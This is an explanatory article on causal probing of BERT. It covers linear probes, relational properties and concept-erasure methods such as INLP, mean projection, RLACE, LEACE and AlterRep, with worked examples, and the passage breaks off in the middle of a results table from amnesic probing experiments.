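# Causal probing of language models and the problem of nonlinearly encoded relational properties

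## Probes, interventions and relational properties

Causal probing tests which properties of a text a language model uses to make a prediction. A researcher edits the model's internal encoding of one property, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural, then lets the model finish its computation and checks whether the output changes. The method is part of interpretability, the study of what neural networks learn and why they behave as they do. It developed from probing, an older and simpler method that only tests whether a classifier can predict a property from the model's internal state.

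The difference between containing information and using it matters in practice because a model can answer correctly by relying on a cue that happens to accompany the right answer in the test data, then fail when the cue is absent. In *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models*, Davies, Jiang and Zhai (2023) therefore compare what a model relies on with what determines the answer. They expect models to handle unfamiliar inputs better when the two match more closely.

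### Layers, representations and masked words

Most of the experiments in this field date from 2018 to 2024 and use BERT, a model that Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) developed at Google. BERT splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of 30,000. Each token starts out as a vector, a list of 768 numbers in the smaller version of the model and 1,024 in the larger. The vectors then pass through 12 or 24 layers. Each layer computes a new vector for every token, mixing in information from the other positions. The output vector for the word "boy" therefore depends on the whole sentence around it.

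A representation, which many papers call an embedding, is the vector that a model computes for one token at one layer. Its 768 entries are unlabeled. No single entry stands for "plural", and a property may be spread over hundreds of entries, so researchers need a tool to find it.

Devlin and colleagues trained BERT mainly on masked-word prediction. They picked 15% of the tokens in each text at random, replaced most of them with a placeholder token, MASK, and trained the model to recover the originals from the words on both sides. After the last layer, an output step turns the vector at MASK into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) uses the example "the boy with the keys MASK the door". The correct verb is "locks", not "lock", because the subject is "boy", even though the plural "keys" is right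 next to the gap. BERT gave the correct verb form the higher probability in 98.62% of test sentences of this type.

BERT is very good at the task. It is also tiny compared with the models of 2026, with 110 million parameters in its smaller version. Canby and colleagues chose it because so much earlier probing work had studied it.

### Probes, and what their accuracy shows

A probe is a classifier trained to predict a property from a model's representations. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces the idea to two studies from 2015 and formalizes it as follows. A model f maps an input x to an output y, computing a representation f_l(x) at layer l. The probe g maps f_l(x) to a property z. To probe for subject number, one runs BERT over many sentences, saves the layer-l vector at the MASK token, and labels each vector "singular" or "plural". One then trains g on some of these pairs,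 keeping BERT frozen, and tests it on others.

The simplest choice for g is a linear probe, which multiplies each number in the representation vector h by a learned weight and adds up the results. The probability of "plural" is then σ(w·h + b), where w is the vector of weights, b is a constant and σ is a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. A nonlinear probe is usually a small neural network with one or more hidden layers, and it can detect patterns that no weighted sum captures.

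Canby and colleagues trained probes that recovered subject number from BERT's last-layer vector at MASK with 99.4% accuracy. This accuracy alone does not show that BERT uses subject number to choose its verbs. As Belinkov points out, researchers train the probe separately from the model, and the probe's score does not depend on the model's output y. The probe would score just as well if the rest of the model ignored the information.

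In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested whether probes could detect a property that the model should not need for its task. The task was natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. From a standard dataset of 392,702 training pairs, they kept the 102,452 in which both sentences had a singular subject. Because subject number never varied in this set, it could not help the model choose an answer. They trained four small sentence encoders on these pairs and probed the sentence vectors for subject number. The probes scored between 75.7% and 79.5%, against 50% for guessing. Probes of encoders trained on an equally large sample with both singular and plural subjects scored only slightly higher, between 76.6% and 81.5%.

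The information came largely from the word vectors the encoders started with, which already carried a good deal of grammar from earlier training. When Ravichander and colleagues started encoders from random word vectors instead, probe accuracy for subject number fell to between 67% and 70%. An automatic parser sorted the sentences, and its labels for subject number matched the reference labels only about 88% of the time, so some sentences with plural subjects probably ended up in the "singular" set. These sentences seem unlikely to explain probe scores almost equal to those of the unrestricted encoders. However, the encoders were older and simpler than BERT.

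Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) provide evidence about BERT itself in *Amnesic Probing*. A linear probe could tell from a word's vector whether the word began a phrase, with 85.1% accuracy against 59.3% for always giving the more common answer. They then removed what linear probes could find of this property and let BERT predict words as before. Its accuracy went from 94.00% to 94.21%. (These figures are high because the words were not masked; with masked words, accuracy went from 57.71% to 56.89%.) A probe could read coarse part of speech with 92.3% accuracy, and removing that property in the same way reduced word prediction accuracy from 94.12% to 61.92%. Across the six properties in the study, they found no correlation between probe accuracy and how much removal harmed word prediction. Six data points could only have revealed a strong correlation, but the phrase-start result is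 enough to show that a model doesn't necessarily use a property just because a probe can read it.

This gap has several possible causes. The interpretability survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) mentions information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses, and probes that detect something merely correlated with the property, as word frequency is with part of speech. A powerful enough probe can also fit noise, which is one reason researchers disagree about how flexible a probe should be.

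### Causal probing on one sentence

The remedy is to change the representation and observe the effect on the model's behaviour. Barez and colleagues credit Giulianelli and colleagues with first showing, in 2018, that a trained probe can steer a model's behaviour. The procedure has four steps when applied to the sentence "the boy with the keys MASK the door".

1. Train a probe for subject number on the MASK vectors of layer l. Canby and colleagues used sentences from Wikipedia, and only those for which BERT's vocabulary contains both the singular and the plural form of the verb.
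2. Run BERT on the test sentence up to layer l. The probe reports "singular". Use the probe to work out an edit to the vector, for example one after which it reports "plural".
3. Put the edited vector in the place of the original and finish the forward pass, that is, run the remaining layers and the output step.
4. Compare the predictions. Before the edit BERT preferred "locks". If it now prefers "lock", the prediction depended on something that the edit changed.

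The phrase "something that the edit changed" is cautious because the edit may have altered more than the grammatical number of "boy", such as what the vector encodes about "keys". It may also have changed the grammatical number of "boy" only partly. Researchers call these two concerns selectivity and completeness, and each needs its own check.

A verb that stays the same is harder to interpret. Barez and colleagues warn that unchanged behaviour does not show that the information goes unused, because the model may hold a second copy or reach the same output by another route. In this sentence, the vector at "boy" could hold a second copy. The edit changes only the vector at MASK, so the layers above can carry the number of "boy" over to MASK again. Canby and colleagues avoided this difficulty by editing the last layer, after which only the output step remains, and measuring the effect on verbs.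 But such a test cannot show what the earlier layers do with number.

Researchers can also measure the change in different ways. Canby and colleagues counted how often the correct verb form still had the higher probability. Elazar and colleagues also counted correct words, but they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence as well to compare the probability distribution over the whole vocabulary before and after the edit, which detects shifts that leave the top word unchanged.

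### Erasure and counterfactual intervention

An edit to the vector at MASK can be an erasure or a counterfactual intervention. Erasure removes the property, so that the representation no longer favours "singular" or "plural". A counterfactual intervention replaces the property's value with another, here "singular" with "plural". Canby and colleagues write erasure as do(Z = 0) and a counterfactual intervention as do(Z = z′), where Z is the property and z′ is its new value. Elazar and colleagues used erasure, reasoning that if a model needs a property for a task, removing it should hurt the model's performance.

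A counterfactual intervention corresponds to an actual sentence. Replacing "boy" with "boys" changes the correct verb to "lock", so the experimenter knows in advance what a model that follows the grammar should predict. Erasure has no corresponding sentence because, as Canby and colleagues observe, English has no nouns without number. Even with "sheep", which looks the same in the singular and plural, a speaker must choose between "locks" and "lock". It is therefore unclear what BERT should predict after a perfect erasure. It might split its probability evenly between the two forms, favour the more common one, or agree with "keys", and none of these would be a mistake. The edited vector may also be unlike any that BERT computes from real text, in which case odd behaviour may reflect the unusual input more than the absence of number.

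The two interventions also support different conclusions. Damage after erasure shows that the model depended on what the edit removed, but not that the model used it in the way grammar requires. *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021) introduced AlterRep, a method for testing whether the model uses the information in that way. After the words "the skater the officers love", the next verb should agree with "skater", because it stands outside the relative clause "the officers love". Suppose an edit makes the verb's vector look as if the verb stood inside the clause. If the model uses clause boundaries as English grammar does, it should now lean towards a plural verb, to match "officers", and the opposite edit should push it towards a singular verb. An edit is less likely to produce the shift that grammar predicts by accident than it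 is to merely damage the model's performance.

### Relational properties

A relational property holds between two or more items, unlike being plural, which is a property a single word such as "keys" has on its own. Three examples show how varied relational properties are.

Hypernymy is the relation "is a kind of". Davies and colleagues tested it with about 2,000 fill-in sentences such as "A laser is a MASK which creates coherent light", where the expected word is "device". The relation runs in one direction, since a device is not a kind of laser. A word can also have more than one hypernym. For example, an orangutan is both an ape and a primate. Masked sentences add a further complication because the model has to supply one of the two related words.

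The distance between two words in a parse tree is a relation whose value is a number. A parse tree links each word to the word it depends on grammatically, and *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (2020) defines syntactic distance as the number of links between two words. In "the boy with the keys locks the door", the widely used Universal Dependencies scheme attaches "boy" to "locks" and "keys" to "boy". The syntactic distance from "locks" is therefore one for "boy", which is four words away in the sentence, and two for "keys", which is right next to it.

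A subject and its verb agree when they match in number. The causal probing experiment above already implicitly involved agreement. The probe at MASK predicts whether the subject is singular or plural. The answer depends on which noun is the subject, and that is a relation between a noun and the missing verb. An edit could turn "locks" into "lock" by making the vector encode a plural subject, or by making it encode "keys" as the subject. A change to "lock" is therefore good evidence that BERT relies on something about the subject at this position, but much weaker evidence about how it determined which noun was the subject.

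### Three ways to probe a relation

A standard probe takes one vector and returns one label. A relation involves at least two words, so the researcher has to either fit the relation into that format or change the format, and either choice loses something.

One way to probe for a relational property is to label each word with its grammatical role, such as "subject" or "object", and train an ordinary probe to predict the label. Elazar and colleagues did this with 41 dependency labels, and their linear probe reached 76.0% accuracy, where always guessing the most common label would have given 11.4%. This approach is convenient for causal probing because there is only one vector to edit. However, the label doesn't identify the other word in the relation. In "the skater the officers love is happy", both "skater" and "officers" are labeled "subject", and nothing in the labels connects "skater" with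 "is" or "officers" with "love". The approach is nearly useless for hypernymy, since almost every noun is a kind of something.

One can instead concatenate the vectors of both words and train a classifier on the result. *What do you learn from context?* (2019) set up a suite of such tasks, called edge probing. The classifier receives only the vectors of the marked stretches of text, such as a verb and one of its arguments, and must predict how they relate. Because the order of the vectors is fixed, "laser, device" and "device, laser" can get different answers. However, the researcher has already picked out the pair, so the probe no longer has to find the related word. It can also score well without comparing the words, by learning that "device" is often the broader term in a pair. The edge-probing study compared its results with word-level baselines to separate the information that context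 adds from what the words alone provide.

A linear classifier has a stricter limit. Applied to two joined word vectors, it gives each word its own score and adds the two scores. Suppose singular and plural subjects score a and a′, and singular and plural verbs score b and b′. To detect agreement, the classifier needs a + b and a′ + b′ to be positive, and a + b′ and a′ + b to be negative. But each pair of sums adds up to the same total, a + a′ + b + b′, which cannot be both positive and negative. The classifier therefore cannot detect agreement from the grammatical number of each word, even if it can decode both numbers perfectly. A probe with a hidden layer can, but it is then unclear whether the model computed the relation or the probe did.

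**A function of two vectors.** The third option is to fix the form of the comparison in advance. Hewitt and Manning did so for parse trees in 2019 with the structural probe, which researchers still apply to large language models. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) writes its distance between words u and v as

d(u, v) = ‖B(h_u − h_v)‖²

Here h_u and h_v are the two representations, and B is a learned matrix that maps their difference to 64 numbers. The formula adds up the squares of these numbers. Training adjusts B so that d(u, v) approximates the number of steps between the words in the tree. An algorithm then predicts the whole tree by finding the shortest set of links that connects all the words. The distance is a quadratic function of the representations, although B is a linear map and people often call the probe linear. The distance formula contains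 products of numbers from the two vectors, which a weighted sum over the joined vectors does not.

A distance is the same in both directions, so it cannot show which of two linked words depends on the other. *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?* (2020) makes this point and notes that Hewitt and Manning used a separate probe for a word's depth in the tree to supply the direction. Distance also doesn't show the type of link. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) counts how many links the probe recovers for each of 42 dependency types, but the probe isn't trained on these types, and it finds a subject link without labelling it as one. *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) raises the same objection to squared distances. The polar probe, which *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*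 (2025) describes as an extension of the structural probe, predicts both type and direction. Distances are also hard to intervene on separately, because the vector at "boy" affects the distance from "boy" to every other word. An edit that moves "boy" away from "locks" will generally change its distances to the other words too.

A bilinear function is an alternative that scores a pair of words as h_uᵀWh_v, a weighted sum of all products of one number from h_u and one from h_v, with the weights given by the matrix W. Swapping the words can change the score, so a bilinear probe can represent the direction of hypernymy. It can also represent agreement. If each vector's component along some direction is +1 for singular and −1 for plural, the product of the two components is +1 when the words match in number and −1 when they do not. However, each relation needs its own matrix, so the 14 lexical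 relations that Davies and colleagues studied would require 14 matrices. The scores for different pairs of words also need not fit together into a tree.

### Which encodings an intervention can reach

A property is linearly accessible when a linear classifier can predict it from the representation better than a constant guess does. For example, subject number is linearly accessible in BERT's last layer, because a weighted sum of the vector's entries is enough to tell most singular subjects from plural ones.

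A property is "arbitrarily encoded", in Davies and colleagues' phrase, when the method that targets it assumes nothing about the form of the encoding. In practice, the method only covers forms that the chosen probe can learn to decode. A more flexible probe widens that range but can't make it unlimited.

An intervention that relies on a probe misses whatever the probe cannot detect. Davies and Khakzar (2024) note in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* that linear probes detect only linearly encoded properties, and that most intervention methods work at a single level of representation, typically the linear one. This makes negative results harder to interpret. When Elazar and colleagues removed information about phrase starts, BERT predicted words as well as before. BERT may not have been using that information at that point, or it may have been using a version that linear probes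 could not detect and the erasure did not affect. The experiment alone cannot establish which explanation is correct.

The problem is worse for relations, because agreement cannot be decoded linearly from two words' grammatical numbers, even when each number can be. An experimenter could still break the relation by erasing number from one of the words, but other computations in the model may depend on that property. Editing the relation while leaving its parts alone requires a method that can act on the combination of the two numbers. Evaluating any causal probing method therefore requires knowing which properties its interventions can change, and in which encodings.

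## Removing or flipping what a linear classifier can read

Interventions based on linear probes change only the part of a representation that affects the probe's score. A linear probe for subject number gives a representation h the score w·h + b, which depends only on how far h extends in the direction of w. If w has length 1, h splits into the component (w·h)w, which determines the score, and a remainder at right angles to w, which has no effect on it. Deleting the component removes the information the probe was using, and reversing its sign makes this probe classify a "singular" vector as "plural".

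Suppose representations have two entries instead of 768. Vectors for singular subjects average (1, 1), vectors for plural subjects average (−1, −1), both are equally common, and each group scatters around its mean by the same amount in every direction. The best linear probe then has w pointing from the plural mean to the singular mean, so w = (1, 1)/√2 and b = 0. Take a singular subject with the vector (3, 1), whose component along w is (2, 2). Erasure subtracts this component and leaves (1, −1), which lies on the boundary between "singular" and "plural". A flip subtracts the component twice and gives (−1, −3), which is as far from the boundary on the plural side as (3, 1) is on the singular side.

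In this example, every sensible way of choosing w gives the same direction. In real representations, the scatter is larger in some directions than in others and entries are correlated, so different methods choose different directions, and some have to delete many directions.

### Iterative nullspace projection

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP) in *Null It Out*, mainly to remove gender from word vectors. Shortly afterward, Elazar and colleagues used it to erase information about phrase starts and parts of speech from BERT's representations.

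1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property. For a property with two values, the classifier amounts to one weight vector w.
2. Multiply every representation by P = I − wwᵀ/(wᵀw), where I is the identity matrix. This deletes the component along w, so the classifier now gives every representation the same score.
3. Train a new classifier on the edited representations, and delete its direction too.
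4. Stop when a new classifier does no better than always guessing the most common value. The product of all the projection matrices is the final edit.

The nullspace of a classifier is the set of vectors h for which w·h = 0, and the projection P moves each representation to the nearest point in that set. If the property has more than two values, the classifier has a weight vector for each value, and one round removes all of their directions.

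A four-point example from *LEACE* (2023) helps explain why one round is often not enough. Let the first entry of each vector be +1 or −1 at random, regardless of subject number. The second entry is the first plus 1 for singular subjects and the first minus 1 for plural subjects. The four equally common vectors are then (1, 2) and (−1, 0) for singular subjects, and (1, 0) and (−1, −2) for plural subjects. A linear classifier can decode number perfectly by subtracting the first entry from the second, so w points along (−1, 1).

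Deleting that direction moves the singular vectors to (1.5, 1.5) and (−0.5, −0.5), and the plural ones to (0.5, 0.5) and (−1.5, −1.5). The singular vectors still have a higher average, so a second classifier can still partly predict number. INLP then deletes that classifier's direction too, which leaves all four vectors at (0, 0). This removes the information about number, but it also erases the first entry, which carried no information about number on its own.

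The same thing happens on a larger scale in BERT. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) reports that INLP took 779 projections to erase 41 dependency labels. BERT's vectors have only 768 entries, so some of these projections must have overlapped, and little of the original vector can have survived.

Deleting w can leave most points in the interior of the two groups easy to separate, partly because of the choice of classifier. INLP typically uses a support vector machine, which places its boundary in the widest gap between the groups. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) explain in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* that only the points on the facing edges of the groups determine where this boundary lies. The many interior points therefore have no influence on w.

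### Mean projection

Haghighatkhah and colleagues proposed mean projection, which finds w from all the points without training a classifier. It averages the representations for each of the property's two values, subtracts one average from the other, and scales the difference to length 1 to get w. It then replaces each representation h with h − (w·h)w, which gives both groups the same mean.

In the four-point example, the singular vectors average (0, 1) and the plural vectors average (0, −1), so mean projection removes only the second entry. The vector (1, 2) becomes (1, 0), which keeps the first entry that INLP destroyed. In Haghighatkhah and colleagues' experiments on gender in word vectors, mean projection needed one projection, while INLP needed 10 to 15.

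A property with n values requires n − 1 directions. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues computed one direction per value by subtracting the mean for all the other values from the mean for that value. This gave 41 directions for the 41 dependency labels. At most 40 of these directions can be linearly independent, because the label means' deviations from the overall mean cancel out.

A few extreme vectors can pull a mean away from the bulk of its group, so Haghighatkhah and colleagues also proposed a version of mean projection that uses the Tukey median, a many-dimensional counterpart of the ordinary median. They proved that even the best linear classifier must make at least a certain number of errors after this projection, but that number is small in high dimensions. With 10,000 vectors of 768 entries in each group, it is 14. The Tukey median also takes a lot of computation in so many dimensions,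 and they recommend mean projection in practice.

### RLACE

Another way to avoid deleting too much is to search directly for the few directions whose removal does the most damage to linear classifiers. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, formulated this as a minimax problem:

min over θ, max over P, of Σₙ ℓ(zₙ, θᵀPhₙ)

Here hₙ is the n-th representation, zₙ is the value of its property, θ is the weight vector of a linear classifier, and ℓ is the classifier's loss. P is a projection that deletes k directions. The search adjusts θ to make the loss as small as possible and P to make it as large as possible. INLP deletes the direction that the current classifier uses, while the minimax problem favours directions whose removal makes every other classifier do badly too. In the four-point example with k = 1, the solution deletes the second entry, as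 mean projection does.

The projections that delete exactly k directions are awkward to search through, because a blend of two of them is usually not a projection. Averaging one that deletes the first entry with one that deletes the second, for example, gives a matrix that halves both. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore allow such blends during the search. The resulting method, relaxed linear adversarial concept erasure (RLACE), repeats three operations:

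- take a gradient step on θ that lowers the loss;
- take a gradient step on P that raises it;
- replace P with the nearest matrix in the permitted set of blends.

A blend only shrinks some directions, and a classifier can compensate with larger weights. The last step must therefore convert the blend to a true projection.

The researcher chooses k, ideally the smallest number that pushes the loss to its maximum. The solution must be found by search for classification, but linear regression has a formula for it. In the regression case, the direction to delete is the covariance between the representations and the property. INLP first deletes the regression weight vector, which generally points in a different direction. Ravfogel and colleagues use this difference to prove that INLP can remove more directions than necessary.

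*Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes TCR, a more recent method that also alternates between fitting a probe and changing the representations to defeat it. After each fit, TCR takes a gradient step that makes the property harder to recover, rather than deleting a direction as INLP does. With a single property and only the edits that RLACE permits, TCR has the same objective as RLACE.

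### The LEACE theorem

INLP and RLACE both train classifiers to find out whether any information is left. *LEACE* gives a condition one can check without training anything. The paper first defines a property as linearly guarded in a set of representations if no linear predictor b + Ah achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant prediction, for any loss that is convex in the prediction. The usual training losses for linear classifiers, such as cross-entropy, are convex.

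The theorem says that the following statements are equivalent, provided that every value of the property occurs:

- the property is linearly guarded;
- the mean representation is the same for every value of the property;
- every entry of the representation has zero covariance with the property.

Equal means imply guardedness by Jensen's inequality. The average of a convex function is at least as large as the function of the average, so under a convex loss, a linear predictor's average loss on representations with singular subjects is at least its loss on their mean. The same holds for plural subjects. If the two means are equal, the predictor's total loss is at least that of making the same prediction for every input. No linear predictor can therefore do better than the best constant prediction.

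For the converse, suppose the plural mean differs from the overall mean. Under cross-entropy loss, the best constant predictor outputs how common each value is. We can improve on this predictor by giving "plural" a small weight vector that points from the overall mean towards the plural mean. On average, this raises the predicted probability of "plural" for plural subjects and lowers it for singular ones. If the vector is small enough, the loss falls, so the property was not guarded.

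The link to covariance is a short calculation. Let Z_j be 1 when the property has value j and 0 otherwise. Then for entry i of the representation,

Cov(h_i, Z_j) = P(Z = j) · (E[h_i | Z = j] − E[h_i]).

Since P(Z = j) is not zero, the covariance vanishes exactly when the mean for value j equals the overall mean.

An edit that replaces h with Ah + b multiplies the covariance between h and the property by A. The edit therefore achieves linear guardedness exactly when A maps the differences between the class means to zero. If the property has k values, these differences span at most k − 1 directions, so guarding 18 parts of speech in BERT requires removing at most 17 directions. In the same experiment, 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 directions and still left part of speech partly readable.

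Mean projection satisfies the condition, so the theorem gives the method a guarantee it had lacked. The theorem also covers spectral attribute removal (SAL), which computes its directions from the covariance matrix and is equivalent to mean projection when the property has two values.

### The smallest edit

Many edits satisfy the condition, including one that sets every representation to zero. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the one that changes the representations least. It has three steps. It first whitens the data, which means transforming them so that all directions have equal variance and none are correlated. It then deletes the directions that covary with the property, and finally it reverses the whitening. As a formula,

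r(h) = h − W⁻¹QW(h − m),

where m is the mean of all representations, W is the whitening matrix and Q is the orthogonal projection onto the directions in which the whitened representations covary with the property. (If the representations do not vary at all in some direction, a pseudoinverse takes the place of W⁻¹.)

For a property with two values, the formula simplifies. Let δ be the difference between the two class means and Σ the covariance matrix of the representations. Let θ = Σ⁻¹δ, which has the same direction as the weight vector that least-squares regression would find. Then

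r(h) = h − [θ·(h − m) / θ·δ] δ.

In this version, mean projection measures how far h extends along δ and moves h along δ. INLP with least-squares regression as its classifier does both along θ. LEACE measures along θ and moves h along δ. In the example with equal scatter, δ and θ have the same direction, so all three methods turn (3, 1) into (1, −1).

LEACE, mean projection and INLP edit the four points differently. LEACE leaves the first entry alone and sets the second equal to the first, so (1, 2) becomes (1, 1). Mean projection sets the second entry to zero, and INLP sets both to zero. The average squared distance between the original and edited vectors is 1 for LEACE, 2 for mean projection and 3 for INLP. LEACE changes the vectors least because it partly reconstructs the second entry from the first, and this reconstruction contains no information about number.

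The same idea explains why LEACE is optimal in general. Approximating each entry of the representation is a separate regression problem, whose solution is the linear combination of entries that best approximates that entry while having no covariance with the property. LEACE solves all of these problems at once. Because no entry's solution depends on the others, the solutions remain optimal however the entries are weighted. LEACE therefore minimizes the average squared distance for every distance defined by an inner product, including Euclidean distance. It also preserves the overall mean, which an orthogonal projection without a correction term can shift.

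However, which edit is smallest depends on which edits are permitted. LEACE is the smallest edit of the form Ah + b, which applies the same formula to every vector without needing its label. If the labels are available, a smaller edit exists, which *LEACE* calls Oracle LEACE. It subtracts from each vector the difference between its class mean and the overall mean. In the two-entry example, (3, 1) becomes (2, 0), half as far from the original as (1, −1) is. Because guardedness is a property of the whole collection of vectors, a probe with w = (1, 1)/√2 can still call (2, 0) singular. But the edited vectors of both classes now fall on each side of the probe's boundary equally often, if their scatter is symmetric.

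Even a small edit can remove information the model needs for a task. LEACE deletes the entire difference between class means, and if plural subjects tend to occur in longer sentences, part of this difference may encode sentence length. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) proposes a variant, SPLINCE, that achieves linear guardedness while preserving the covariance between the representations and a chosen task label. Its edit can't be smaller than LEACE's, but it may reduce task performance less.

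### Flipping a property with AlterRep

AlterRep makes counterfactual interventions using the directions that INLP finds. *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* applied it to whether a word is inside a relative clause, but the method works the same way for any property with two values, such as subject number, with singular as the positive value and plural as the negative one.

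1. Run INLP for m rounds, and keep the m weight vectors, scaled to length 1. They are at right angles to one another.
2. Split the representation h into its components along these vectors and the remainder h_N, which is what INLP would leave.
3. To make h plural, give every component a negative sign. To make it singular, give every component a positive sign.
4. Multiply the components by a constant α and add the remainder back.

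Written as formulas, the two edited vectors are

h⁻ = h_N − α Σ |w·h| w

h⁺ = h_N + α Σ |w·h| w

where each sum runs over the m vectors w. Adjusting the signs one at a time is necessary because h may lie on the singular side of one classifier and on the plural side of another. After the edit, all m classifiers report the same value.

With α = 1 and one direction, making (3, 1) plural gives (−1, −3), the mirror image from the earlier example. Making it singular leaves it unchanged because it was already on the singular side. The relative clause experiments used α = 4 and m = 8. With α = 4, the example vector would become (−7, −9), which is much further from the plural mean than plural vectors typically are, unless they are very widely scattered. A larger α makes an effect on the model's output easier to detect, but also makes it more likely that the model is reacting to an unusual input.

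Choosing m involves a similar compromise. If m is too small, h_N retains readable information about the property's old value, so the edited vector contains contradictory evidence. If m is too large, AlterRep also reverses components that have little to do with the property. With m = 768, the directions would span the entire representation of the smaller BERT model.

AlterRep also relies on the boundary between the classes passing through the origin, because its formulas contain no intercept and a vector counts as positive whenever w·h > 0. Class means of (1, 1) and (−1, −1) meet this condition. If the means were (5, 5) and (3, 3), both would count as positive, and a flip would move a typical singular vector to (−5, −5), which resembles neither class. Centering the data first avoids the problem.

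Finally, a reflection preserves a vector's distance from the boundary. A vector that was barely singular becomes barely plural, and the model may respond much less to it than to a clear case. AlterRep guarantees that the classifiers' predictions change, but the new vector may not resemble one that BERT would compute for a real plural subject.

### What linear guardedness does and does not rule out

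A linear classifier can still do better than chance when a property is linearly guarded, because guardedness concerns convex losses and accuracy is not a convex loss. Suppose that, along some direction, three quarters of the singular vectors are at +1 and the rest are at −3, while three quarters of the plural vectors are at −1 and the rest are at +3. Both groups have a mean of zero, so number is linearly guarded, but the rule "singular if positive" is right 75% of the time. Logistic regression would not find this rule, because its loss is lowest when the weight is zero.

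*Null It Out* defined guardedness by accuracy, and by that definition number is not guarded here. This difference in definitions explains why Haghighatkhah and colleagues regard extreme vectors as a weakness of mean projection, although *LEACE* proves that mean projection always achieves linear guardedness. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) similarly notes that AUROC, a common measure of how well a score ranks one group above another, can still differ from chance level when the means are equal. Testing the accuracy of a fresh probe is therefore worthwhile even after an edit proven to achieve linear guardedness.

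The guarantee also holds only for the distribution that supplied the means and covariances. On new data from the same source, the means will differ slightly, and on a different kind of text they may differ a lot. Even within the original data, a property can be guarded overall but readable in a subset. Ravfogel and colleagues give the example of biographies with gender erased, where a linear classifier may do no better than guessing across all professions but still succeed among nurses. They address this by training each INLP classifier on a single, randomly chosen profession. In causal probing, an experimenter might similarly fit an eraser for subject number on ordinary sentences and then test it on sentences like "the boy with the keys MASK the door", where another noun stands between subject and verb. If the class means differ there, some of the linear information about number will survive.

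A more serious limitation is that the rest of the model is not linear. After INLP reduced a linear classifier's accuracy on gender in word vectors from 100% to 49.3%, a neural network with one hidden layer still reached 85.0%. After mean projection, a nonlinear classifier reached 81.6% in experiments by Haghighatkhah and colleagues. BERT's later layers also contain networks with hidden layers, so they may be able to use information that linear guardedness does not cover.

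Later layers may also turn the remaining information into a form that linear probes can read again. *LEACE* proposes concept scrubbing, which erases the property at every layer. It fits LEACE to the first layer, edits the representations there, passes them to the next layer and repeats the process. Each edit changes the inputs of all later layers, so erasers fitted to the unedited model might miss something. In some models, repeated edits made the vectors grow without limit, which can happen because LEACE's projection is not orthogonal. Mixing in some of SAL's orthogonal projection stopped the growth, and the mixture still achieves guardedness because both edits do. Concept scrubbing still removes only linearly accessible information at each layer.

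Guardedness can fail after even a single output step. In *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022) studied log-linear models, which compute a linear score for each possible answer and convert the scores into probabilities with the softmax function. They show that, under certain assumptions, a downstream model that chooses between two answers cannot recover the erased property, but that in some cases one can construct a model with more than two answers that recovers it indirectly.

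Linearly erasing grammatical number from a model's last layer doesn't ensure that the predicted probabilities are free of it. Suppose one coordinate of the representation, t, is always 0 for plural subjects and either +1 or −1, equally often, for singular ones. Its mean is zero in both groups, so grammatical number is linearly guarded. Now suppose the model chooses among three words with scores 2t, 0 and −2t. For plural subjects, the softmax gives each word a probability of one third. For singular subjects, the word with score 0 gets only 12%, whichever sign t has. A linear classifier that takes these probabilities as input can therefore tell singular from plural. The same could happen in BERT, whose output step also ends in a softmax, over a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens.

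The table compares the five methods. Its guarantees apply to the representations used for fitting, at the layer where the edit takes place.

| Method | Erasure or flip | What it assumes about the encoding | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | Erasure | Linear classifiers can find the property, one set of directions at a time | The classifiers it trained become useless; whether a new one would succeed is an empirical question |
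| RLACE | Erasure | The linearly readable information fits in k directions, with k set by the researcher | At an exact solution with large enough k, no linear classifier beats a constant under the chosen loss; the search may fall short of this |
| Mean projection | Erasure | The property shows up as a difference between class means | Linear guardedness |
| LEACE | Erasure | The property shows up as a difference between class means | Linear guardedness, with the smallest average squared change of any edit of the form Ah + b |
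| AlterRep | Flip | The property has two values, INLP's directions capture it, and the boundaries pass through the origin | All m INLP classifiers report the chosen value |

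## What linear interventions found in language models

Most experiments that edited language models with linear probes used INLP, the oldest of these methods. These experiments provide good evidence that BERT uses part of speech, grammatical number and relative clause boundaries when it predicts words. But in some experiments an erased property became readable again in later layers, and in one study a model kept answering correctly after the answer itself was erased.

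### Amnesic probing of BERT

Elazar and colleagues erased six properties from the last layer of the smaller BERT model. Two were whether a word begins a phrase and whether it ends one. The others were coarse part of speech (12 values), fine-grained part of speech (45), type of named entity, such as person or place (19), and dependency label (41). For each property, they fitted INLP to the vectors of 100,000 tokens, edited the vectors and counted how often BERT's output step still predicted the right word.

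Any large edit can harm predictions, so *Amnesic Probing* includes two controls. The random control deletes as many directions as INLP did, chosen at random. If this does as much harm as the erasure, the harm from the erasure is not evidence about the property. The selectivity control appends the correct label, encoded as 32 numbers, to each edited vector and retrains the output step. This should restore the model's accuracy if the erasure removed only the property.

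The table gives word prediction accuracy with unmasked words, which was 94% before the edits.

| Property | Directions deleted | After erasure | After random deletion | After erasure, with the correct label added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% | 73.8% |
| Fine-grained part of speech | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% | 92.7% |
| Coarse part of speech | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% | 97.3% |
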